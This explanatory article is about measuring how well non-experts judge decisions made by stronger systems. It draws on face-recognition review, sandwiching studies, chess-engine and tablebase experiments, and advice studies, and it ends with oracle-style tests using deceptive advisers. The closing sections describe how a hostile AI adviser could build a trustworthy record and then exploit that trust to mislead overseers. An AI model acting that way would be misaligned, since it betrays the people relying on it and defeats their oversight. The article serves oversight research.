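# Testing Lay Judgements of Superhuman Decisions Against Known Answers

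## How a lay verdict is checked against a known answer

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that the system proposes something and a person approves or rejects it. For example, a border officer confirms that a traveller matches a passport photo, or a manager signs off on a plan. This works well enough while the person understands the task at least as well as the system does. Once the system is better at the task, nobody present can tell whether the person's verdict is right. A colleague with the same training has the same blind spots, and asking the system to grade its own overseer would defeat the purpose of oversight.

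In chess, forecasting, mathematical proof, trading and medicine, researchers either know the right answer already or learn it later, so they can count the mistakes a weaker judge makes when assessing a stronger decision maker's choices. A *lay observer* is anyone who judges a decision without the skill to have made it, so even a good club player is a lay observer of a chess engine. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between the observer and the decision maker. The *verdict* is the observer's judgement, and the *ground truth* is the record of what was correct, which must come from a source other than the observer.

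### The four parts of a test

In such a test, an observer judges whether a decision is sound and records a verdict, ideally with a degree of confidence, before the known answer is revealed. Some of the decisions must be unsound, because an observer who approves everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The experimenters may allow the observer a written rationale, a chat with an AI assistant or no help at all, and each option makes it a different test.

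Medicine has long run similar tests, with a scan or a blood test in the observer's place. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, uses "index test" for the test being evaluated and "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing who has the disease. Only an error-free reference standard counts as a gold standard. The checklist covers whether the people reading the index test knew the reference result, and whether the people setting the reference result knew what the index test showed. The second problem is easy to overlook. If a panel of experts learns, before ruling on a decision, that the observer rejected it, their ruling will partly reflect the observer's verdict, and the observer's score will be too high.

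Face recognition is a fairly clean example involving AI. The best systems now outperform people at telling whether two photographs show the same person, yet staff with no special training still review the matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, ran four commercial systems on photographs of about 2,000 people whose identities they had on record, and picked out pairs of different people that a system would have declared a match. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then saw nine of these false matches and three true ones, and rated every pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Here the decision is the system's match, the verdict is the volunteer's rating and the ground truth is the identity record. The volunteers had no help and were not told what the system had decided,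 so the study tested their own ability to compare faces but not how a system's answer influences reviewers at a real checkpoint.

### Two errors, and why one score hides them

A *false acceptance* is accepting an unsound decision, and a *false rejection* is rejecting a sound one. Anyone can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything, or false rejections by accepting everything, so neither rate means much without the other. In the face study, the volunteers accepted between 8.5% and 21% of the false matches, depending on how strict a setting the match had passed. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

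Two terms from medical statistics describe how well an observer's verdicts match the known answers. If an unsound decision counts as the disease, *sensitivity* is the share of unsound decisions that the observer rejects, and *specificity* is the share of sound decisions that the observer accepts.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions, of which 90 are sound. The observer accepts 85% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones, which gives a specificity of 85% and a sensitivity of 40%. The counts look like this (the halves are averages over many such batches):

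| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76.5 | 13.5 | 90 |
| Unsound | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 82.5 | 17.5 | 100 |

The observer is right in 80.5 of 100 cases, accepting 76.5 sound decisions and rejecting 4 unsound ones. Someone who accepted every decision would be right in 90, so the observer's raw accuracy is worse than having no observer. The verdict still carries some information, because 76.5 of the 82.5 accepted decisions are sound, or 92.7%, compared with 90% of all decisions.

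Accuracy does not show this because it is an average of specificity and sensitivity, weighted by the shares of sound and unsound decisions. When 90 of 100 decisions are sound, nine tenths of the weight falls on how the observer judges sound decisions. If half the decisions are unsound, the same observer's accuracy falls to 62.5%, but accepting every decision scores only 50%. The two scores are equal when about 73% of decisions are sound. Above that share, accepting every decision is more accurate, so as the AI system improves, the observer looks less useful on this measure even though their ability to tell sound decisions from unsound ones has not changed.

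Accuracy also counts every error as equally bad, which is one of the objections to it in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). The observer in the example stops four unsound decisions but also rejects 13.5 sound ones. This is worthwhile only if an unsound decision does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as losing a sound one. That is probably true of a drug dose and probably not of a film recommendation.

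### Telling apart, and where the line falls

Signal detection theory, which comes from statistics and the psychology of perception, separately measures how well an observer can tell sound decisions from unsound ones and how readily the observer says yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI outputs.

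Imagine that each decision leaves the observer with an impression of soundness, somewhere on a scale from weak to strong. Impressions vary, so the sound decisions form one bell curve and the unsound decisions form another, further down the scale. The observer draws a line and accepts whatever falls above it. The index *d'* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Two acceptance rates are enough to work it out:

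$$d' = z(\text{share of sound accepted}) - z(\text{share of unsound accepted})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Accepting 85% of the sound decisions puts the line 1.036 standard deviations below the centre of the sound curve. Accepting 60% of the unsound ones puts it 0.253 below the centre of the unsound curve. The difference is 0.783, so *d'* is about 0.78. A value of zero would mean that the verdict had nothing to do with soundness. At 0.78 the curves still overlap heavily: faced with one sound and one unsound decision side by side, this observer would pick the sound one about 71% of the time.

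The position of the line is the *criterion*. A stricter observer with practically the same *d'* might accept 65% of the sound decisions and 35% of the unsound ones. On the batch of 100 that observer's accuracy is 65%, down from 80.5%, though the two see equally well. (Psychologists often call *d'* "sensitivity", which is a nuisance, since the medical term means something else. Here the word keeps its medical meaning.)

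The criterion is easy to shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, a puzzle with a known answer. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without explanations. Neither overall accuracy nor *d'* differed significantly between the groups. But the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that the theme was there, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown. People who knew more about the task tended to have a higher *d'*, but their knowledge did not protect them from the shift.

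Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction when the overseers were language models. They planted errors in restaurant recommendations, and varied how detailed an account of checking came with each recommendation and whether the customer reviews shown as evidence were labelled with the restaurant they described. The overseers caught nearly every error in all conditions, as expected, since they were always shown the evidence against the bad choice. But in the most susceptible model, false rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced such false rejections but did not eliminate them. These results are not evidence about people, but they show that an overseer can catch almost every error and still be useless because it rejects nearly everything.

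*d'* depends on which mistakes the observer sees. Edakoth and colleagues sorted their false matches by how strict a setting each would have survived. The volunteers' *d'* was 1.81 for pairs that passed settings allowing between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, but 1.24 for pairs that passed settings between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A stricter system makes fewer mistakes, but people also find the remaining ones harder to detect. The choice of system mattered as well. At the strictest settings, *d'* ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across four products with comparable error rates. The researchers deliberately chose the most similar pairs within each range, so the absolute values are pessimistic. The decline is still worrying, because a *d'* measured on a weaker system's mistakes will probably overstate how well the observer can judge a stronger system.

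Bossuyt and colleagues note that a medical test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and with the tests they have already had. A lay observer's error rates likewise depend on who the observer is, what kind of help they get, and which mistakes appear in the decisions they judge.

The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. It also fails when an observer accepts all or none of either kind, because *z* is then infinite. This happens very often with only three true matches per volunteer, so Edakoth and colleagues pooled their reviewers and calculated *d'* for the group.

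### Sandwiching, and knowing when one is right

In AI research, this kind of test goes back to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, who called it *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone will be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can still check their work.

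Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a 5,000-word story for which they had five minutes, and could question a chat assistant that was often wrong. On the exam questions, they got 57% right unaided and 75% with the assistant, whose own best score was 66%. On the stories, they got 49% right unaided and 77% with the assistant, whose best score was 67%. People and model together therefore did better than either alone, but each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each task for outperforming the model unaided. Excluding them is defensible, because they left no capability gap to study, but it also removes people whom the assistant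 might have failed to help.

The participants also stated how confident they were, which allows a check on *calibration*. An observer is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts given at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is separate from *d'*, because an observer who can barely tell sound from unsound may still be perfectly calibrated by reporting near-even odds every time. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects both qualities. Bowman and colleagues sorted the answers into five levels of confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, and averaged the gaps. If answers at 42% confidence are right 39% of the time, the gap at that level is 3 percentage points.

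On the exam questions, the assistant roughly doubled this error, from 6 points to 12. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, which turned mild underconfidence into mild overconfidence. The problem was worst at the highest confidence level. When the participants' pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 88% of the time on the stories and only 81% on the exam questions. Some of these exam errors occurred because participants believed a false claim that sounded plausible. The 81% figure may be the study's most worrying result for oversight, because people stop checking when they are nearly certain.

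The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers do not, so they could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. This feedback seems to have made little difference (accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work), but it meant that participants did not have to do the hard part, deciding without feedback that a method is good enough to rely on. Researchers have since tried the design with debating models and, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), with mostly simulated non-experts specifying websites. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

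### Good decisions and good outcomes

So far the ground truth has been a fact that someone could look up, but often the only thing anyone can look up is the decision's outcome. A family that insures its house and has no fire has lost the premium, but the decision to insure was still sensible. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) gives definitions that decision analysts generally share: a good decision is consistent with what the decision maker knows and prefers, and a good outcome is one that the decision maker likes. Luck can give a good decision a bad outcome, or a bad decision a good one. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) concludes that an answer key made of outcomes measures the wrong thing, and adds that a key of correct choices is often impractical to obtain.

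Scoring verdicts against outcomes can greatly understate an observer's accuracy. Suppose luck reverses the result one time in five in the earlier batch of 90 sound and 10 unsound decisions, so that 18 of the sound decisions end badly and 2 of the unsound ones end well. An observer who judges every decision correctly accepts all 90 sound decisions and rejects all 10 unsound ones. But an answer key based on outcomes marks 26 decisions as bad (18 sound and 8 unsound), and the observer rejected only 8 of them, which gives a measured sensitivity of 31%.

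*An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (2020), which has people steer a simulated drill through uncertain rock, takes the usual view that one outcome reveals little about a decision but a long run of outcomes should reflect the decision maker's skill. If a decision maker's choices succeed 60% of the time and coin-flipping would succeed 50% of the time, it takes about 100 independent decisions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. A single well in the benchmark involves 14 decisions, few enough that a weak strategy can still produce a good result. Even a long run measures only the decision maker's overall record. It doesn't show which of the 100 decisions were sound, and scoring an observer's verdicts requires knowing that.

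Ground truths therefore differ in how strong a conclusion they can support. An identity record is exact, while a chess engine's estimate of a position or an expert panel's ruling is approximate. Random errors in an approximate answer key make observers look less accurate than they are. Errors that observers share with the key make them look more accurate, because if the panel and the observer are fooled by the same plausible surface, their agreement counts as success. Some answers are available at once, as when a computer checks a proof, while others must wait for *resolution*, the moment when the outcome of a forecast or decision becomes known. Some outcomes, such as trading profits and patients' recoveries, also depend partly on luck. People who already know the outcome tend to judge the decision by it, so the order of events in the test matters as much for outcomes as for answer keys.

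Checking verdicts against later outcomes is also harder when the verdicts have consequences, because if an observer's rejection stops a decision, nobody finds out how it would have gone. False acceptances eventually show up in the record as losses or complications, but false rejections don't show up at all. An overseer who learns only from that record will probably come to reject too many decisions. An experiment can avoid this by carrying out or simulating every decision regardless of the verdict, which is easy in chess but rarely acceptable with patients.

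## Chess positions scored by an engine

A chess program can evaluate moves that were never played. It can score the move a player chose, the moves the player passed over and the moves an overseer would have vetoed, so wrongly rejected moves can be identified as clearly as wrongly accepted ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that programs had definitely overtaken people by 2005. Even the world champion is therefore a lay observer of a good engine.

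### From a search to a number

A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation function. The search goes through the legal moves in a position, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on. With about 30 legal moves a turn, there are some 810,000 sequences after four plies (a ply is one move by one player), so for most of the game the search cannot reach the end. It stops at some depth, and the evaluation function turns each position reached into a number, measured in pawns. An *engine evaluation* of +0.7 means that White's advantage is worth roughly seven tenths of a pawn, even if both sides have the same pieces, and −0.7 means the same for Black.

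The engine then works backwards from those numbers, assuming each side always picks its best move. Suppose White can move a knight or a rook. Black has two replies to the knight move, which lead to +2.0 and +0.3, and two replies to the rook move, which lead to +0.8 and +0.9. Black would answer the knight move with the reply that leads to +0.3, so the rook move is better, at 0.8 to 0.3, even though the knight move would give White +2.0 if Black replied badly. An engine that has already evaluated the rook move can reject the knight move as soon as it finds the +0.3 reply, because Black's other replies cannot raise the knight move's value. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, is a large part of how engines look 25 or 30 plies ahead.

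Engines evaluate positions in different ways. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Stockfish and Leela in 2020, Stockfish used rules that human experts had written, while Leela used a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network as well.

Researchers score a move by comparing the engine's evaluation after it with the evaluation after the best move available, and they must decide how big a drop counts as an error. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, used the engine's best moves as their benchmark for professional play. According to Silicon Canals, their later paper, published in May 2026, applies the same idea to more than 200,000 moves by elite players and counts a move as high quality only if it matches Stockfish's first choice. A move that is a hundredth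 of a pawn worse therefore fails. That may matter little in a study of how fast people decide, but it would make a poor answer key for testing an overseer, who would be marked wrong for approving good moves.

Pawns are also an awkward unit, since what people care about is winning. Sune Fischer and Radu Pannan used 405,460 past games to convert one into the other, and Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, relied on their figures when choosing positions for an experiment. An advantage of 0.7 pawns corresponds to a 60% chance of winning and one of 2.4 pawns to an 80% chance, if a draw counts as half a win. Both figures fit the curve

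$$W = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-P/4}}$$

where *P* is the advantage in pawns and *W* the expected score. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Going from a level position to one pawn ahead raises the expected score from 50% to 64%, but going from five pawns ahead to six raises it only from about 95% to 97%. A blunder of one pawn is therefore about six times as costly in a level game. These are averages over the people who played those games, and a beginner with an advantage of 2.4 pawns may well lose.

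### Exact results for positions with few pieces

Near the end of the game, an exact answer can replace the estimate. A *tablebase* lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. The program that builds it works backwards from the checkmates, without using an evaluation function. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

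Even a tablebase's answers depend on the rules it applies. A player can claim a draw once fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, so a tablebase that ignores this rule will list some positions as won that the defender could draw. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves.

Tablebases allow a very direct test of lay verdicts. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied how people choose among endgame moves. The version published in 2026 includes an experiment in which 3,966 online players judged moves they had not chosen. Each player saw up to 25 endgame positions with one legal move highlighted, and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. Winning, drawing and losing moves were equally common, so a player who guessed, or who called every move winning, would be right about a third of the time.

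The players were right about 63% of the time. They misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves, so they got about half of the drawing moves wrong. They made more errors on moves with greater depth, which is roughly a move's distance from the end of the game under best play. Every 10 extra units of depth added about 6 percentage points to the error rate, or about 10 points when Salant and Spenkuch compared different moves in the same position. A one-standard-deviation increase in depth raised the error rate by 9 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of replies open to the opponent raised it by 2.

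An overseer's error rate will be lower on decisions whose benefits appear quickly than on those whose benefits appear slowly, even in the same game with the same rules. This is a problem for oversight, because much of a superhuman player's advantage probably lies in moves whose point appears late. Recording more verdicts on shallow positions would not reveal the problem.

The study is a limited test of oversight because a losing move isn't necessarily a mistake. In one of its positions, two different rook moves both lose, and when a player's position is already lost, every move loses. The participants judged where a move leads, but an overseer would also have to know whether a better move was available.

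### When the key is an estimate, and when a good move looks bad

No tablebase covers positions with more pieces, so the answer key is only as accurate as the engine. A 25-ply search will miss a danger that first appears at ply 40 unless the evaluation function happens to detect some sign of it. Engines are also known to misjudge fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break. An engine may report an advantage of several pawns in such a position even though the game is a draw. Engines sometimes also give contradictory evaluations to positions that must have the same value.

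Researchers can guard against engine errors by choosing questions whose possible answers lie far apart. Bouacida and colleagues used positions in which one side had an advantage of either 0.7 or 2.4 pawns, as evaluated by a search of 25 to 30 plies. The engine would have to be wrong by more than 0.7 pawns for a different option to be closest to the true value. Bouacida and colleagues also note that modern engines tend to agree on such evaluations. This agreement is reassuring about random errors, but less so about errors that all engines share, such as misjudging fortresses.

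A test also needs bad moves, and their source matters because an observer's *d'* on one set of mistakes need not hold for another, as the face recognition results showed. The mistakes of an engine weakened to the level of a club player are a doubtful stand-in for the mistakes of people, and may be no better a guide to those of a strong AI system. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that weakened engines do not play like people. They limited Stockfish to 15 search depths and checked how often each version picked the move that a human had played. The strongest version was the best predictor at almost every level of human skill, even for fairly weak players. To predict human moves well, they had to train a neural network called Maia on human games.

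Sound moves are a problem too, because they can look like errors to a human. The simplest reason is that the observer never considers the line of play that justifies the move. A player who sees a queen given up for nothing may not look far enough ahead to find the checkmate nine moves later. The engine's style adds to the difficulty. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) measured tension by treating the pieces as a network of interactions, and compared human games with engine games of matched skill. Engines kept the tension high throughout, and Stockfish's play grew tenser the deeper it searched. Tension in human games rose with the players' rating, but people may tend to simplify when the position strains their memory or they feel under pressure. A club player who would have traded pieces long ago might think it careless to leave them all in contact.

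Sometimes, though, a person is right to reject an engine's best move, because the engine chooses it on the assumption that play will continue at the engine's level. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a person who takes the advice may be unable to find the follow-up moves and can end up worse off. They therefore propose choosing recommendations by the value of the resulting position to a human player, which they estimate from data on how people play.

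The correct verdict on a move depends on who will play the moves that follow. Suppose a sharp move is worth 2 pawns to an engine that follows it up perfectly, and a quiet move is worth 1. If a club player has to play on and would mishandle the sharp position, rejecting the sharp move is sensible, but an answer key based on engine evaluations would score it as a false rejection. The key is right if the engine will also make the later moves. Anyone who tests human verdicts on an AI system's plans also has to establish who will carry out the plans.

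### Players who could not tell good advice from bad

Bouacida and colleagues ran their experiment alongside chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. The 102 participants saw 20 positions from real games and chose one of four evaluations for each: −2.4, −0.7, +0.7 or +2.4. They had eight minutes for each set of ten positions, then received an adviser's answers to the same set and had four minutes to revise their own. The researchers paid each participant $10 in vouchers if one answer, drawn at random from all their answers, was correct.

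Both advisers were human. The strong one, an International Master, got 75% of the positions right. The weak one, a casual player, got 15% right (3 out of 20). That is below the 25% expected from guessing, though about one guesser in four or five would do as badly. Every participant got advice from the strong adviser on one set of ten positions and from the weak adviser on the other. About half of the participants knew which adviser was advising them. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be either.

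Chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the researchers didn't use an engine as the adviser. This choice makes the study less like oversight of a superhuman system, but the capability gap was still large. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the strong adviser was rated 2,335 and the average rated participant 1,490. With that lead, the stronger player should score about 99% in games between the two. Nearly half of the participants had no rating, and most of these were probably weaker still.

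Without advice, the stronger half of the participants evaluated 41.8% of all positions correctly and the weaker half 31.2%. Someone who could always tell which side was better, and tossed a coin to decide by how much, would score 50%. So even the stronger players must often have been wrong about who was winning, or very bad at judging by how much. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after each kind of advice. Its starting figures differ slightly from the overall ones because each covers only the positions on which players received that kind of advice.

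| | Before strong advice | After strong advice | Before weak advice | After weak advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 41.2% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 38.4% |
| Weaker players | 32.9% | 42.5% | 29.4% | 26.1% |

Strong advice raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points in both groups. Weak advice seems to have lowered it by three or four points, but drops of that size could easily be due to chance. The study mainly tested whether good advice narrows the gap between stronger and weaker players, and found no significant evidence that it does.

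The gains were small because players mostly kept their own answers. The next table covers the cases where a player's first answer differed from the adviser's. (In the remaining cases players switched to some other answer.)

| | Weaker players kept theirs | Weaker players took the adviser's | Stronger players kept theirs | Stronger players took the adviser's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be strong | 46.8% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
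| Known to be weak | 78.8% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Not identified | 64.3% | 27.3% | 79.7% | 15.3% |

About half the time, players stuck to their own answer against an adviser they knew was much better than they were. Bouacida and colleagues estimated how much this lowered players' scores by comparing the results with a simple rule of always following a more accurate adviser and ignoring any other. On positions with strong advice, the rule would have added 30.0 percentage points to the weaker players' final score and 22.0 points to the stronger players'. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it assumes that players know how accurate they and the advisers are. But the losses are large, and weaker and stronger players who knew that the adviser was strong also lost 27.7 and 21.1 points, respectively.

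The researchers also calculated the score of a player who always recognised the right answer when either they or the adviser had it. Such a player would have scored 38.8 points more than the weaker players actually did, and 32.9 more than the stronger players. Most of that gain would have come from trusting the right person. Recognising which of that person's answers were wrong would have added only another 9 to 11 points.

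Participants who didn't know which adviser they had were closer to the position of a lay overseer, who has to judge a decision on its content. The study found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. After adjusting for the player's rating and how wrong their first answer was, they kept their own answer 1.9 percentage points less often when the advice came from the strong adviser, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Knowing the adviser's identity increased that difference by 16.8 points.

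Without any extra insight into chess, players could have got a clue about which adviser they had by counting how often it agreed with their own first answers. The strong adviser agreed with the stronger players' first answers about 42% of the time and the weak adviser about 27%. This is a weak clue, since on a set of ten it amounts to about four matches against three. It was even less useful to the weaker players, because agreement with a player who knows less is weaker evidence that the adviser is good. But even with no idea which adviser they had, players would have done better on average by following all the advice, since the two advisers' combined accuracy was 45%.

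The advice was a single number, with no reasons or sample line of play, and players had 24 seconds per position to revise. They could do little except look at the position again. An adviser who explained the evaluation might have helped them judge it, but might also have misled them.

It is unclear why the players were so stubborn. They answered five questions about how much they like to be in control. The working paper *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) reported a link between liking control and keeping one's answer, but the journal version finds no such link after accounting for each player giving many answers. Overconfidence and reluctance to abandon an answer that took effort remain plausible explanations. The players can't simply have been unaware of the gap in skill, because ratings make it obvious.

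### Advice that is always right

Several experiments measure what happens when players are shown the engine's best move. For *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 players, 36 of them with master titles, from 55 countries to play full games under three conditions. In some games the system revealed the best move at critical moments (an *action signal*). In others it indicated only that the moment was critical (an *attention signal*), and in the rest it gave no help.

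Action signals improved the current move the most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals helped less at the critical moment but led to better play afterwards. Both kinds were better than no help. An attention signal alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while novices needed more explicit guidance.

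The researchers attribute the later mistakes to a loss of effort and concentration. They say players moved quickly when someone had done the thinking for them and were then unprepared for the next decision. The problem that Narayanan and colleagues describe could also contribute, since the engine's move may lead to a position that suits an engine but that the player then has to handle alone.

This experiment measures how people use correct advice, but it cannot show whether they can judge advice, because none of it was wrong. A player who followed every signal without looking at the board would have made no false acceptances, and the results cannot be used to calculate sensitivity or *d'*. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) has the same limitation. It recommended the best moves in simple puzzles with no explanation, an empty explanation or a useful one, then tested whether people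 had learned the tactic. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) comes a little closer to oversight, because its players shared a game with an AI partner and could decide during play how much control to keep. However, it models when people take over, not whether they were right to do so.

An experiment with Connect Four did vary the quality of the advice. Two players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Mathematicians and programmers solved the game in 1988, so the result of any position under perfect play is known, as in a chess tablebase but from the first move onwards. In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?* (Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis, 2024), people played ten games with help from a neural network that had received a low, medium or high amount of training. On each turn the player proposed a move, saw the network's recommendations and then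 made a final choice. Some players saw the recommendations as categories and others as probabilities.

Players improved with the highly trained network but soon reached a plateau, because they relied on it uncritically. They relied too little on advice from the less trained networks. Showing players probabilities instead of categories did not change their skill or their choices.

In the Lebanese experiment, by contrast, tournament players ignored a much better adviser half the time. Reluctance to change one's mind cannot fully explain the difference, because people in both experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice. But the tournament players had trained for years at the task and got no feedback between answers. The Connect Four players were dealing with a machine and could see how their games turned out over ten rounds. That is probably enough to learn whether a machine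 is generally good, but it is less clear that they could learn which of its moves were bad. In both studies, people relied on the adviser according to their overall impression of it, and a superhuman system that is usually right will make a very good impression.

Long exposure to a stronger player might teach observers to judge its moves, and chess offers some evidence on this. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2026), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players. The quality of play improved fairly steadily over four decades, and the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when powerful computers and the internet became widely available. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not yet produced a significant improvement among the best players, who had every incentive to study the engines' moves and unlimited access to the answers.

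## Chess games with honest and deceptive advisers

The weak adviser in Lebanon was trying to get the answers right. An AI system with aims of its own might deliberately give bad advice that people are likely to accept. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study this problem. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages. The hope is that people can reject an oracle's harmful answers, which assumes they can recognise them.

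### One adviser of unknown loyalty

At the start of a game, the player is randomly assigned either a friendly adviser, trained to help the player win, or a hostile one, trained to make the player lose. Both advisers are much stronger than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which kind they have. Hostile advisers are common enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it, so a player can gain from the advice only by following it selectively.

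Miller and colleagues chose chess because machines already play it at a superhuman level and the methods behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could probably train the advisers too. They also thought AlphaZero's alien style might make people less inclined to treat it as human. Because training would take millions of games, programs would fill every role at first, and people would replace the program in the player's role later. The player would pick a move before seeing the advice, so researchers could tell whether the advice changed the player's choice. They could then find out how likely an adviser has to be friendly before a well-trained player listens to it at all. A player who ignored all advice below a 40% chance of friendliness would be a less promising result for oracles than one with a threshold of 20%.

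The best move can look strange, and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. A friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend moves whose merits the player can see, and so give up some of its advantage in skill.

### When blind trust pays

A player who cannot judge advice can sometimes still do better by following it. Suppose a prize lies behind one of *N* doors, the adviser knows which, and the player may open only one. A friendly adviser names the right door and a hostile one names a wrong door. If the adviser is friendly with probability *p*, following the advice wins with probability *p* and guessing wins with probability 1/*N*, so following is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors, even an adviser with only a 15% chance of being friendly is worth following.

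The threshold is so low because the player has little to lose. Bad advice costs more in an even chess game, where the player has a fair chance alone. Suppose the player wins a share *u* of games alone, *a* by always following a friendly adviser and *b* by always following a hostile one. Blind trust then pays when

$$p > \frac{u-b}{a-b}$$

For the doors, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *u* is 1/*N*, which gives the same threshold as before. In an even game where friendly advice wins 99% of the time and hostile advice 1%, following the advice helps only if the adviser is friendly more than half the time. In a nearly lost position, where the player would win 5% of the time alone and 85% with friendly advice, a 6% chance that the adviser is friendly is enough, even if hostile advice always loses. Miller and colleagues point out that a player in such a position may follow advice out of desperation, in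 which case researchers can't infer anything about the player's ability to judge it. They suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning to spot these cases.

### How an adviser can earn trust

Game theorists distinguish two kinds of equilibrium in games where one side doesn't know the other's type. In a *separating equilibrium*, the types behave differently, so the uninformed side can tell them apart. In a *pooling equilibrium*, they behave alike, so the uninformed side learns nothing about which type it faces. A friendly adviser wants separation, so it needs to do something that a hostile adviser could not or would not copy.

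Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player opens two doors and gets a suggestion before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize and the rest nothing. Suppose there are ten doors and the prizes are worth 100 and 10. A friendly adviser first names the door with the great prize. If the player finds it there, they trust the second suggestion too and collect the small prize. Otherwise they ignore the second suggestion.

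A hostile adviser could earn the same trust by naming the great prize first, but it would gain nothing. The player would already have 100, and the most the adviser could then do is keep the small prize out of reach. If it names an empty door instead, the player has to guess among nine doors and wins about 12 on average. The first door named therefore shows which type the adviser is, provided that the adviser has a reasonable chance of being friendly (more than one in ten, with these numbers). Otherwise the player would do better to ignore the adviser from the start.

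Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, in which case the player loses 1,000. A hostile adviser would willingly give away 100 to be trusted with the second choice. It will copy anything a friendly adviser does to earn that trust, so no separating equilibrium exists. If both types name the great prize first, the player learns nothing about the adviser from finding it, and the original odds that the adviser is friendly still apply. With these numbers, the second suggestion would beat a random guess only if the player was initially at least 88% sure that the adviser was friendly.

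A good record is therefore strong evidence of friendliness only if a hostile adviser would lose more by building it than it could gain from being trusted. This matters for overseers who judge a system by its general record, as people in the Connect Four experiment seem to have done.

The proposal also has limits, several of which Miller and colleagues state. Chess would not prepare people for a system that could manipulate its overseers into acting against their own interests. Developers who outwit a chess adviser might wrongly conclude that they could handle a far more capable system. The results may not carry over to other tasks, so Miller and colleagues suggest also trying other games and simulated design problems. But a hostile adviser on a design problem could produce something dangerous, such as bridge plans that contain a hidden flaw and that a real engineer might later use.

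### Two games with human advisers

In October 2023 Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, set out to try a similar idea with human advisers, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces a chess program with help from three stronger players, two of whom are lying and want the player to lose. *Deception chess*, the call for volunteers on Chess.com, compares the player to someone doing AI research with help from a possibly malicious AI.

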